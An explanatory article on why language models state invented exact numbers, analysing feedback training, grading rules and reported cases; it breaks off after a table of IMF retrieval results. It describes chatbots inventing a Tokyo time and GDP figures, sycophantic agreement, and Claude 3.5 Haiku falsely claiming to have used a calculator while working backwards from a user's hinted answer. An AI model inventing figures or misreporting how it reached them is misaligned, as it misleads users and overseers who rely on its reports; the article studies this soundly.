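# False precision and invented numbers in the wrong answers of language models

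## What false precision is and how feedback training works

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the speaker's evidence allows. The scientific convention is to report no more digits than the measurement supports. The problem now also arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they answer questions on almost anything in fluent prose that often contains figures.

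Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people live in a small town whose true population is 31,000. The chatbot might answer "48,317 residents" or "about 50,000". Both answers are wrong by similar amounts, 17,317 and 19,000 people. The first is slightly closer, but it is falsely precise because it gives a single exact value, as if somebody had counted. Readers can see that "about 50,000" is an estimate and that it covers anything between, say, 45,000 and 55,000.

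If the true population were instead 47,900, the rounded reply would be correct and the exact reply would still be wrong, even though the exact reply misses by only 417 people and the rounded one by 2,100. Extra digits make a statement easier to refute, which is useful if the speaker has evidence for them, but a speaker who gives them without evidence is pretending to know more than they do.

The "precision" in "false precision" is the everyday kind, meaning how finely a number is stated. Metrology, the science of measurement, uses the word differently. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy*, an entry in the vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes, defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. A chatbot that replied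 "48,317" twenty separate times would be precise in this sense, but for the town of 31,000 its answer would still be 17,317 too high.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people usually understand round numbers as approximations and take a number like 52 as exact. Rounding 52 to 50 is normally acceptable, but reporting 50 as 52 can seem misleading. Speakers also round on purpose when they do not know the exact value, so a round number works as a hedge. The reply "48,317" lacks that hedge, and people tend to take extra digits as a sign of confidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

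### Granularity

Dates, places and descriptions can also be too exact, so researchers use a broader term, granularity, for how fine or coarse an answer is. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, give the example of the skateboarder Tony Hawk, who was born in San Diego, in California and in the United States. All three statements are true, but they differ in granularity. *Granuscore* distinguishes granularity from the amount of detail in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" has more detail than "the skateboarder won the competition", but both refer to the skateboarder at the same level of granularity.

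A less specific answer lets a speaker state what is known and leave out the rest. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of a model that produces a different birthday for Albert Einstein each time someone asks, but always in 1879, so the supported answer is "1879". Adding "probably" to a full date, as in "probably March 10, 1879", does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

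They also put a price on the choice. A correct answer at level $\ell$ earns the share of the initial uncertainty that it removes:

$$G(\ell)=\frac{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega^{\star}\right)}$$

For dates, $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is a window of 1,000 years, $\Omega(\ell)$ is the width of the answer, and $\Omega^{\star}$ is the finest width on the scale, one day. A correct day scores 1 and a correct year about 0.54. Any wrong answer scores −1, including a wrong day in the right year, and "I don't know" scores 0. A speaker who is certain of the year and has probability $p$ of naming the right day has an expected score of $2p-1$ for naming the day. That beats the guaranteed 0.54 for naming the year only when $p$ exceeds about 77 percent. Without the penalty for errors, the threshold drops to 54 percent. The best granularity therefore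 depends on both what the speaker knows and how the scoring rule treats mistakes.

Yona (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, found that language models using standard text generation tend to give specific answers that are often wrong. An alternative method sampled several answers to each question and combined them into one consistent with all of them. When grading accepted less specific answers, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The models had usable information that was lost when they answered too specifically.

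### Three forms of unsupported number

An over-exact figure is one given for a real quantity that someone could count, but of which the speaker has at best a rough idea, as with the town of 48,317 residents. Rounding the figure fixes the problem if the rough idea is sound.

A chatbot may write that it is "87% confident" in an answer with no measurement behind the number. Rounding an invented percentage to "about 90%" does not help, because the rounded number has no measurement behind it either. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a confidence percentage can arise. A separate method may estimate the uncertainty and supply the number, or the model may generate the percentage as text, as it does every other word. A percentage generated as text could still be informative, and the test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.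 If a model is well calibrated, about 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with 45% confidence are correct.

The remaining form is a score or calculated result that was never computed. A reply might give a supplier a "weighted risk score of 7.4 out of 10" when nobody has chosen any weights, or report an average of figures that no program added up. Invented percentages and calculations are both spurious quantification, which means putting numbers on a claim without any measurement or computation to support them.

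People made up numbers long before chatbots did. The statistician Philip Stark coined the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then treating it as meaningful because it is a number. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, Stark (2022) criticizes statistical models that human experts built, with examples from earthquake forecasting, cost-benefit analysis and university rankings. He borrows a rule from his colleague David Freedman, that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless somebody has first put one in. In the same way, a risk score of 7.4 has no basis without weights and ratings to calculate it from. Stark also argues that some uncertainties cannot be expressed as probabilities. If he is right, no percentage would be correct for some questions, however carefully a model arrived at it.

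Exact numbers are often legitimate. "48,317" would be a proper answer if the model had counted, copied the figure from a census table, or calculated it from data it could show. Models with access to a search engine or a program that runs code can do all of these. A confidence percentage can also have a real basis. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about a famous person's dates and places, and looked for the most precise value on which at least 16 agreed. A model that reported "16 of 20 attempts gave 1879" would be reporting a count, which measures consistency. A model can repeat the same error 20 times, so Ellinger and Groh checked correctness separately against outside references.

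A figure looks the same whether or not it is based on evidence. A reader who has the census table can check it in a minute, but often the reader has no such table or no time. The figure is then an unverifiable number, which means that this reader cannot check it with the time, tools and sources at hand.

### How feedback training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then adjust it so that its answers please the people who judge them. This is called feedback training, or technically reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. They first trained the model on example answers that people had written, and then began the feedback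 training.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to the same request from best to worst, four to nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

A reward model learns their choices. This is a second language model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward $r$. Its training rests on the assumption that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

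$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose that, for the town of 31,000 people, 60 percent of raters choose "48,317" over "about 50,000". A reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score the over-exact reply about 0.4 higher, although both replies are wrong.

The language model then writes answers to a new set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its starting version.

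An answer's truth affects this procedure only through the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to consider truthfulness, but put helpfulness to the user first during training. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that raters choose the better of the answers on offer, which is often not correct. Sometimes every answer on offer is wrong. Some rating scales allow a tie, but those with an even number of steps do not. On those scales, a rater who cannot tell whether 48,317 or 50,000 is nearer the truth must still pick one.

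The procedure has changed since 2022. Lambert describes feedback training as one of several stages, alongside a newer method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Under that method, a wrong final number earns no reward, however exact it is. Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and machine judgments in the latest models is unknown. Evidence about human raters may therefore describe only part of what shapes a current chatbot.

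### What would have to be true

For feedback training to reward false precision and spurious quantification, four claims would have to hold together:

1. Models produce such numbers in wrong answers.
2. Readers credit the numbers.
3. Raters and reward models prefer answers that contain them, even when the answers are wrong.
4. Training on those preferences makes the numbers more frequent.

Each claim needs different evidence. Collected answers can show that models produce unsupported numbers if someone checks each figure and confirms that it didn't come from a search or a calculation. A few examples are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. Testing whether confidence percentages are accurate requires a large sample, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get about one in ten answers wrong when it states 90 percent confidence.

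Researchers can test whether readers believe the numbers by showing people the same claim with more or fewer digits. The results may not apply to raters, who work for pay, follow written instructions and may have time to look things up.

Raters' preferences are harder to isolate. A correct exact figure deserves a better score than a rounded one, so a general preference for exact answers is weak evidence that raters reward false precision. A better test compares a specific wrong answer with a vague wrong answer and keeps everything else equal, including length and assertiveness (how confidently an answer is worded). Reward models need the same test separately because they reproduce raters' choices imperfectly. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of raters who were not in their training data about 70 percent of the time.

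Even if raters clearly preferred exact figures, that would not show that feedback training teaches models to produce them. Models read many exact figures before feedback training and could have picked up the habit then. Only a comparison of the same model before and after feedback training, or with and without it, can separate the two origins. In an early comparison of this kind, the trained model invented less. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the user's text contains, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it started from. Some of that drop may be due to InstructGPT's training on example answers written by people. The result also may not extend to facts such as the population of a small town, because a rater has to search for those but can check a summary against the text on the screen.

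## Why an unchecked exact number can earn more reward: the theory

A rater who cannot look up a town's population can judge the answer only by its wording. People who give exact figures usually know them, so exact wording is a fairly good sign of knowledge in a human speaker. A language model can produce equally exact figures without knowing the answer. If raters reward those figures anyway, feedback training will make them more common.

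### Why exact numbers are usually informative

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation follows unspoken rules of cooperation. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) summarises these rules as saying only what one knows to be true, staying relevant, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, and avoiding needless complexity. Listeners interpret what they hear by assuming that speakers are trying to follow these rules. In a pilot study, Zhang and Schwarz described two reports of a marathon winner's time, "2 h 48 min" and "2 h 48 min 2.92 s". Of 45 participants, 82 percent thought the longer report was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind, although neither report mentioned the runner-up. They inferred a tight race from the digits because there would otherwise be little reason to give hundredths of a second.

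Listeners tend to take a round number as approximate and other numbers as exact. A road sign near Zurich airport announces a stop sign in 103 metres, which strikes visitors as absurdly exact, although "100 metres" would look normal. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* explains the difference by a mild preference for short expressions and a strict requirement to be truthful. Suppose a number used loosely covers two units on either side. A speaker who means "roughly 39" could say "forty", which is shorter, so a listener who hears "thirty-nine" concludes that the speaker means exactly 39. "Forty" could be meant either loosely or exactly, but if all values were equally likely beforehand, the loose reading is the safer assumption because it covers five values (38 to 42) and the exact reading covers only one.

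Length explains only part of this. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds more approximate, because people divide hours into quarters. Krifka therefore adds a preference for prominent points on a scale. Even a speaker who has an exact value may round it as a hedge. *Modeling (im)precision in context* gives the example of a wristwatch that might be a few minutes off.

Researchers disagree about whether listeners hear round numbers as approximate. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) ran four experiments comparing round and non-round numbers. Participants recognised that speakers may use round numbers loosely, but did not interpret them loosely themselves. If this holds generally, many readers will take "50,000 residents" as exact too, and an unsure speaker needs to add "about". This would not undermine the theory,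 which only requires that an answer with exact digits look better informed than an openly approximate one.

An approximate answer can also be too vague to use. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants rank estimates by preference, and described the results as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one example, participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. About 90 percent preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contained the correct answer.

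Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by comparing the error with the precision that the speaker claimed. In outline, their model adds two costs:

$$L=\frac{|t-m|}{g}+\alpha\,h(g)$$

Here $t$ is the true value, $m$ is the midpoint of the estimate, $g$ is its width, $h$ is a function that grows with width, and $\alpha$ is the weight the listener puts on informativeness. The midpoint of "140–150" misses the truth by 14, or 1.4 times its width, while the midpoint of "50–300" misses by 16, or only 0.06 times its width. The wide range is far more accurate on this measure, so participants must have cared a good deal about informativeness.

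For the town of 31,000 people, the rounded reply scores much better on the same measure. "About 50,000", read as 45,000 to 55,000, misses by 1.9 times its width. "48,317" implies accuracy to within one person and misses by more than 17,000 times its width. But a reader who doesn't know the true population $t$ can't calculate the accuracy term and can see only how narrow each answer is, so the exact reply looks better.

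Timing has a similar effect. A later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), points out that listeners reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but can reward an accurate one only when they learn the outcome. A rater chooses between two answers within minutes and may never learn which was right.

The same paper shows that the precision of people's estimates is a useful but flawed signal of accuracy. Students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with estimates as wide or narrow as they liked. They tended to make smaller errors on the questions where they gave narrower estimates, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. But their ranges were much too narrow. When asked for ranges that would contain the truth 95 percent of the time, students succeeded 43 percent of the time, and the median student would have had to make the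 ranges 17 times as wide.

People are most likely to give overly precise answers when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that respondents often gave more precise answers than their confidence supported, particularly when no answer could be both safe and informative. Respondents could avoid this conflict by saying "don't know" when the experiment allowed it.

### Why the signal fails when digits cost nothing

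Somebody normally has to count or look up an exact figure, and a person who invents one risks embarrassment. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged lost less trust.

These deterrents make exactness informative because they discourage people who don't know the answer from giving an exact figure. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all speakers know a town's population. If 80 percent of those who know give an exact figure, but only 10 percent of those who don't, then about 89 percent of exact figures come from people who know. If the deterrents disappear and those who don't know also give exact figures 80 percent of the time, that share drops to 50 percent. Listeners then can't use exactness to judge whether a speaker knows the answer, and those who still trust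 exact figures will often be misled.

A language model can write "48,317" about as easily as "about 50,000", even if no count supports it. Ulmer and colleagues add that users can assess only the response, not the reasoning or intent behind it, and that people who consult a model for information often know too little to judge whether the response is plausible. Embarrassment does not deter a model either, and an unsupported figure lowers its reward in training only if a rater or grader marks the figure down.

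Readers might trust an exact number less when it comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz found that an exact price lost its extra influence when participants believed a computer program had calculated it. The theory therefore applies only to the extent that people treat a chatbot's figures as they would a person's.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Automatic tests, like raters, push models towards exact answers. The best-known account of how tests do this is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It opens with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

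Some of these errors arise before feedback training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues deduce from this that if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They argue that the errors persist after further training because most tests reward guessing.

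Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, which is better than zero however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers.

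The same rule penalises answers that are true but coarse. Suppose a model has good grounds to think there is an 80 percent chance that a person's birthday is in autumn, but has no idea which day. Autumn has about 91 days, so each has about a 0.9 percent chance of being the birthday. If the grader accepts only the exact day, "in autumn" scores zero even when it is true. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always says "in autumn" would be right about 800 times but earn no points. It would rank below a model that always names an autumn day, which would earn about nine points despite being wrong about 991 times.

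Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing invented facts. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

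The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. At a threshold of 50 percent the penalty is 1 point, and at 90 percent it is 9. At 75 percent it is 3, although the paper misprints this as 2. With a penalty of 3, naming a day in the autumn example has an expected score of almost −3, so the model should abstain.

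The penalty alone would not make "in autumn" worth answering. The grader must also give credit for correct coarse answers, as the scoring rule of Ellinger and Groh does. It is hard to decide how much credit to give. A comment on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* describes the problem for human estimates: rewarding accuracy alone encourages people to widen their ranges, and it is unclear how large a reward for narrow ranges should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore the size of an error and degrees of uncertainty.

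Their argument is also about tests graded against a known correct answer. Guessing can raise a model's score on these tests because the guess might be correct, but a wrong date earns no more than an abstention. They support the claim with a proof and a survey of tests, not an experiment in which changing the grading changed a model's behaviour. A rater who does not check the answer, however, may prefer an exact answer that is wrong.

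### A worked example with raters

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Raters compare two answers to a question about a birthday, "30 September" and "sometime in autumn". The true date is 12 November. Raters who do not check the date choose "30 September" 60 percent of the time because it seems more helpful. Those who check find that it is wrong and choose it only 10 percent of the time.

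If raters check one comparison in ten, the wrong date wins

$$0.9\times 0.60+0.1\times 0.10=0.55$$

of the time. If they check two in ten, it wins 50 percent of the time and has no advantage. Beyond that, it loses more often than it wins.

The break-even point depends on how often raters prefer the exact answer when they don't check. If they chose it 70 percent of the time without checking, they would have to check a third of comparisons to remove its advantage. The break-even point also depends on whether the coarse answer is true, which is why checking helps in the birthday example. If a town has 31,000 people and the replies are "48,317" and "about 50,000", a rater who looks up the population finds both wrong and may choose between them at random. The exact reply then keeps some advantage until raters check every comparison.

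A reward model turns these choices into scores. Under the formula used in feedback training, an answer that wins 55 percent of comparisons scores higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Someone reading the raters' choices might well miss a preference this small.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Feedback training looks for answers with high rewards while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. In the ideal case this has an exact solution:

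$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the trained model gives it with probability $\pi^{*}(y)$. The reward is $r(y)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from where it started.

Suppose that the starting model names an exact day in 20 percent of its answers and says "in autumn" in the other 80 percent. The odds are 0.25 to 1. With a reward gap of 0.20 and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies them by $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.86 to 1, so exact days now make up about 65 percent of answers. The result is very sensitive to how often raters check:

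| Comparisons checked | Wrong exact answer wins | Reward gap | Exact answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 94% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 3% |

It is just as sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the same 55 percent preference would raise exact answers only from 20 to 23 percent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to analyse sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.1 here is 10 in the paper.) It proves that training makes an undesirable behaviour more common exactly when answers showing it have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the other answers. Nothing in the proof is specific to agreement, so it also applies to unsupported exact numbers.

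When training pressure is very weak, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in those averages to the raters' preferences. If the reward model can reproduce those preferences, the difference depends on the average log-odds of winning across pairs of answers. An average win rate above 50 percent does not guarantee a higher average reward, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins.

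This matters for invented numbers because some are much easier to catch than others. Suppose that nine in ten exact answers look plausible and win 60 percent of their comparisons, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1 percent. Exact answers win 54 percent overall, but their average reward is slightly below that of the coarse answer. Very weak training would therefore make them slightly rarer. At $\beta=0.1$, training would remove almost all the absurd figures but increase the plausible ones so much that exact answers would rise from 20 to about 93 percent of all answers. Training on the judgments of raters who catch only obvious mistakes could produce a model that makes more exact claims, nearly all of them plausible.

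Shapira and colleagues also tested the sycophancy mechanism. For each question containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others. This supports the mechanism, but it does not show that reward models score exact figures higher.

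### What would break the argument

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions and acknowledge that real systems satisfy them only approximately. Reward models learn from limited data, and developers have limited computing power. The birthday example also gives every exact answer the same reward and assumes the two replies differ only in granularity. Training by this formula cannot create a new behaviour, so if the starting model never named an exact day, the trained model would not either.

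Checking could work better than the example suggests, because an exact figure is easier to search for than a vague one and might prompt raters to look it up. It could also work worse, because the example contains only wrong exact answers, while real comparisons include correct ones, which should win. A reward model that cannot distinguish correct exact answers from wrong ones will give both the same score. If half the exact answers are right and win 90 percent of the time, and the other half are wrong and win 30 percent of the time, exact answers win 60 percent overall. The reward model would then favour the wrong ones too, even though raters had mostly rejected them.

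Heavier penalties for error can make up for infrequent checking. Comparisons ordinarily count equally, whether the rater looked up the date or guessed. If raters check 10 percent of comparisons, counting each checked one 2.25 times would cancel the advantage of the wrong exact answer, just as checking 20 percent with equal weighting would.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. The equivalent penalty in the birthday example would be 0.20 for every unsupported exact date. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect such dates. Agreement is at least partly visible in the conversation, although Shapira and colleagues expect any detector to make errors. An unsupported date looks the same as a supported one, so a detector would need outside information, which again takes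 the effort of checking.

Raters might also distrust exact figures from the start. Zhang and Schwarz report that precision stops influencing people when they consider a speaker untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent on the subject. Raters who have often caught chatbots inventing figures may react the same way. If they chose the exact date only 45 percent of the time, exact answers would fall from 20 to 3 percent under the same formula. The direction of the effect therefore depends on raters' preferences, which only experiments can measure.

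## Wrong answers observed in use: exact figures and calculations with nothing behind them

Determining whether a language model invented a number requires evidence in each case of where the number came from, not just whether it is correct. The model may have copied a wrong number from an outdated page or guessed a correct one.

### A clock time without a clock

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an October 2024 exchange with a commercial chatbot. The user asked what time it was in Tokyo, and the chatbot answered 3:47 PM. The user asked whether it was sure, and pointed out that it had no real-time access. The chatbot apologised, agreed that it had no real-time data, and wrote that it should not have given a specific time.

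The transcript does not include the actual time in Tokyo, so 3:47 could have been right by luck, though a blind guess at the minute is right only about once in 1,440 attempts. Without a clock, the chatbot could still have given a less precise answer that it had grounds for, such as that Tokyo is nine hours ahead of Greenwich Mean Time.

The apology is weaker evidence than it looks, because the user supplied the reason for doubt and models tend to agree with users. A chatbot that had received the correct time from the user's device might have apologised too. Asking only "are you sure?" would have been a better test, but DeVilling does not name the model, so nobody can repeat the exchange with it.

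Two causes probably combined to produce this answer. People almost always state the time as an hour and a minute, so a model that imitates human text will use that form. The form requires a minute, and a model without a clock can only guess one.

In another of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without access to any delivery records tells a user to expect a parcel in "3-5 business days". DeVilling calls the reply fabricated, which seems harsh because it gives a range based explicitly on typical shipping times. A reader can tell from this wording that nobody has looked up the particular parcel, whereas an exact time like "3:47 PM" gives no such hint.

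DeVilling blames feedback training for these answers, arguing that raters prefer confident replies. One transcript from a fully trained chatbot isn't enough to test this explanation, because it doesn't show how the model answered before that training.

### Growth rates for 1973

The Market Research Society, a British professional body, asked several chatbots and search tools for the quarterly percentage changes in the United Kingdom's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, for 1973. It chose a year from before the web because it assumed that only a few specialist sites would have the data. The Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) compares the answers with official figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The tests ran on 4 and 5 June 2025, and the products have changed since. The table shows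 some of the answers, in percent.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, online | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, offline, run 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, offline, run 2 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
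| Llama 3.1, offline, run 3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1, offline, run 4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

Copilot gave the official figures on its second attempt. Claude gave no figures, although the right ONS page was among its sources. Perplexity gave a different answer each time.

Every answer in the table has one decimal place, as the official figures do. Perplexity's answers were too inaccurate to justify that precision. They missed the official figures by between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points and showed growth in all four quarters, although output fell in the second half of the year. Their format was the same as that of Gemini's answers, and the Market Research Society notes that all the answers were within believable bounds.

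ChatGPT's wrong figures were real measurements that were out of date. They matched an older ONS page that was still online, and the ONS had since revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 points each. The testers suspected that Copilot's first attempt also came from an outdated page, but its figures matched neither of the two ONS pages they compared.

The summary at the top of Google's search results was further off, with 9.6 percent for the first quarter and "3.7% or 13.2%" for the fourth. The 3.7 may be a real figure for a different quantity. The four official quarterly changes compound to

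$$1.049\times1.002\times0.991\times0.996\approx1.037,$$

which is growth of 3.7 percent between the last quarter of 1972 and the last quarter of 1973. The summary may have mixed up growth over a year with growth over a quarter. If so, someone measured the number and the error lies in its label.

Meta's Llama 3.1 is a clearer case of guessing. The testers ran it without web access, so its figures could come only from what it had retained from training. They asked the same question four times in one conversation. The answers for the fourth quarter ranged from −0.9 to 3.6 percent, and in no quarter did all four runs agree on whether the economy had grown or shrunk. A model that gives different birthdays for Einstein, all in 1879, can still answer with the year, but Llama's answers didn't agree even on a less precise claim, so the supported answer was "I don't know". Someone who asked only once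 would have seen one set of figures, each stated to a tenth of a percent, without seeing how much they varied.

The testers also ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 offline. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its guesses appear in the log. It gave annual growth as about 5 to 6 percent, then guessed quarterly changes of 2, 0.5, 3 and −1 percent. As a check, it wrote that these added up to around 6 percent, which matched the annual rate, but they add up to 4.5. It later settled on 4, 3, 5 and −2 percent and again gave the total as about 6 percent, when it is 10.

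The final reply was more careful. Its guesses were as poor as Llama's, but it gave them as whole percentages, called them speculative and referred the user to the ONS. A model can therefore label its guesses as such, at least when it has already acknowledged in its written reasoning that the data are missing.

The testers repeated their question and did not challenge the answers. Repetition has an advantage over a challenge like the one in the Tokyo exchange because it doesn't reveal what the user suspects, but its results can be hard to interpret. When the testers asked ChatGPT again on a later day, it declined to answer and explained how to calculate the changes from source data, which could reflect chance, a change to the product or a failed search.

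### A calculation that the model claimed to have run

Readers can find the errors in DeepSeek's sums by redoing the addition, but usually they see only a claim that a calculation took place. To check such a claim, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. In its working, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one.

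The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built a more readable stand-in for the model from parts that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which parts influenced each piece of the answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, they saw the model compute the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. They found no sign that it had calculated the cosine, and it seemed to be guessing.

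The guess may have been informed. If an angle is random, its cosine is within 0.1 of 1 or −1 about 29 percent of the time, and within 0.1 of zero only about 6 percent. A model that had picked up this pattern could favour certain digits without calculating anything. Lindsey and colleagues mention this possibility and say their method cannot rule out computations it fails to detect. Anthropic's shorter account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), puts the finding more strongly, as "no evidence at all" of a calculation. That wording is accurate, but the method captures only part of the model's computation and could have missed a calculation. The firmer evidence is that the model had no calculator, so its claim to have used one is false whatever the trace shows.

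In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have calculated a final answer of 4 by hand. The model's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer. The trace showed the model working backwards from 4 to 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the internal parts that represented "4", "5" and "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's working led to the new answer. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

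The researchers detected this only because they varied the suggestion and saw the answer change to match it. If 23,423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is a fair approximation. A reader who checked it with a calculator might have concluded that the model had calculated the cosine and rounded it.

A correct result can also come with a false account of how the model got it. Anthropic reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Asked how it reached 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. It did calculate the sum, but not by the method it described. The steps a model writes out are therefore weak evidence that it calculated anything, whether the result is right or wrong.

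Both DeVilling and Lindsey and colleagues call such answers "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling applies the term to the way a system produces text and does not attribute intentions to it. The cosine trace shows that the suggested answer shaped the working, but it doesn't settle the question of intent, because the researchers could not explain why the model used the suggestion.

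The researchers who studied the cosine case chose artificial problems and had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The cosine case shows that one model claimed a calculation it had not run, but not how often that model does so. Newer systems can often run code, which lets them do the calculation and leaves a record that others can check.

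### How many figures are wrong

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested the retrieval of official statistics on a larger scale. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7, a group of seven large economies, from 2018 to 2025. The figures were to come from the latest edition of the IMF's own *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports the results:

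| How they asked | Number of prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

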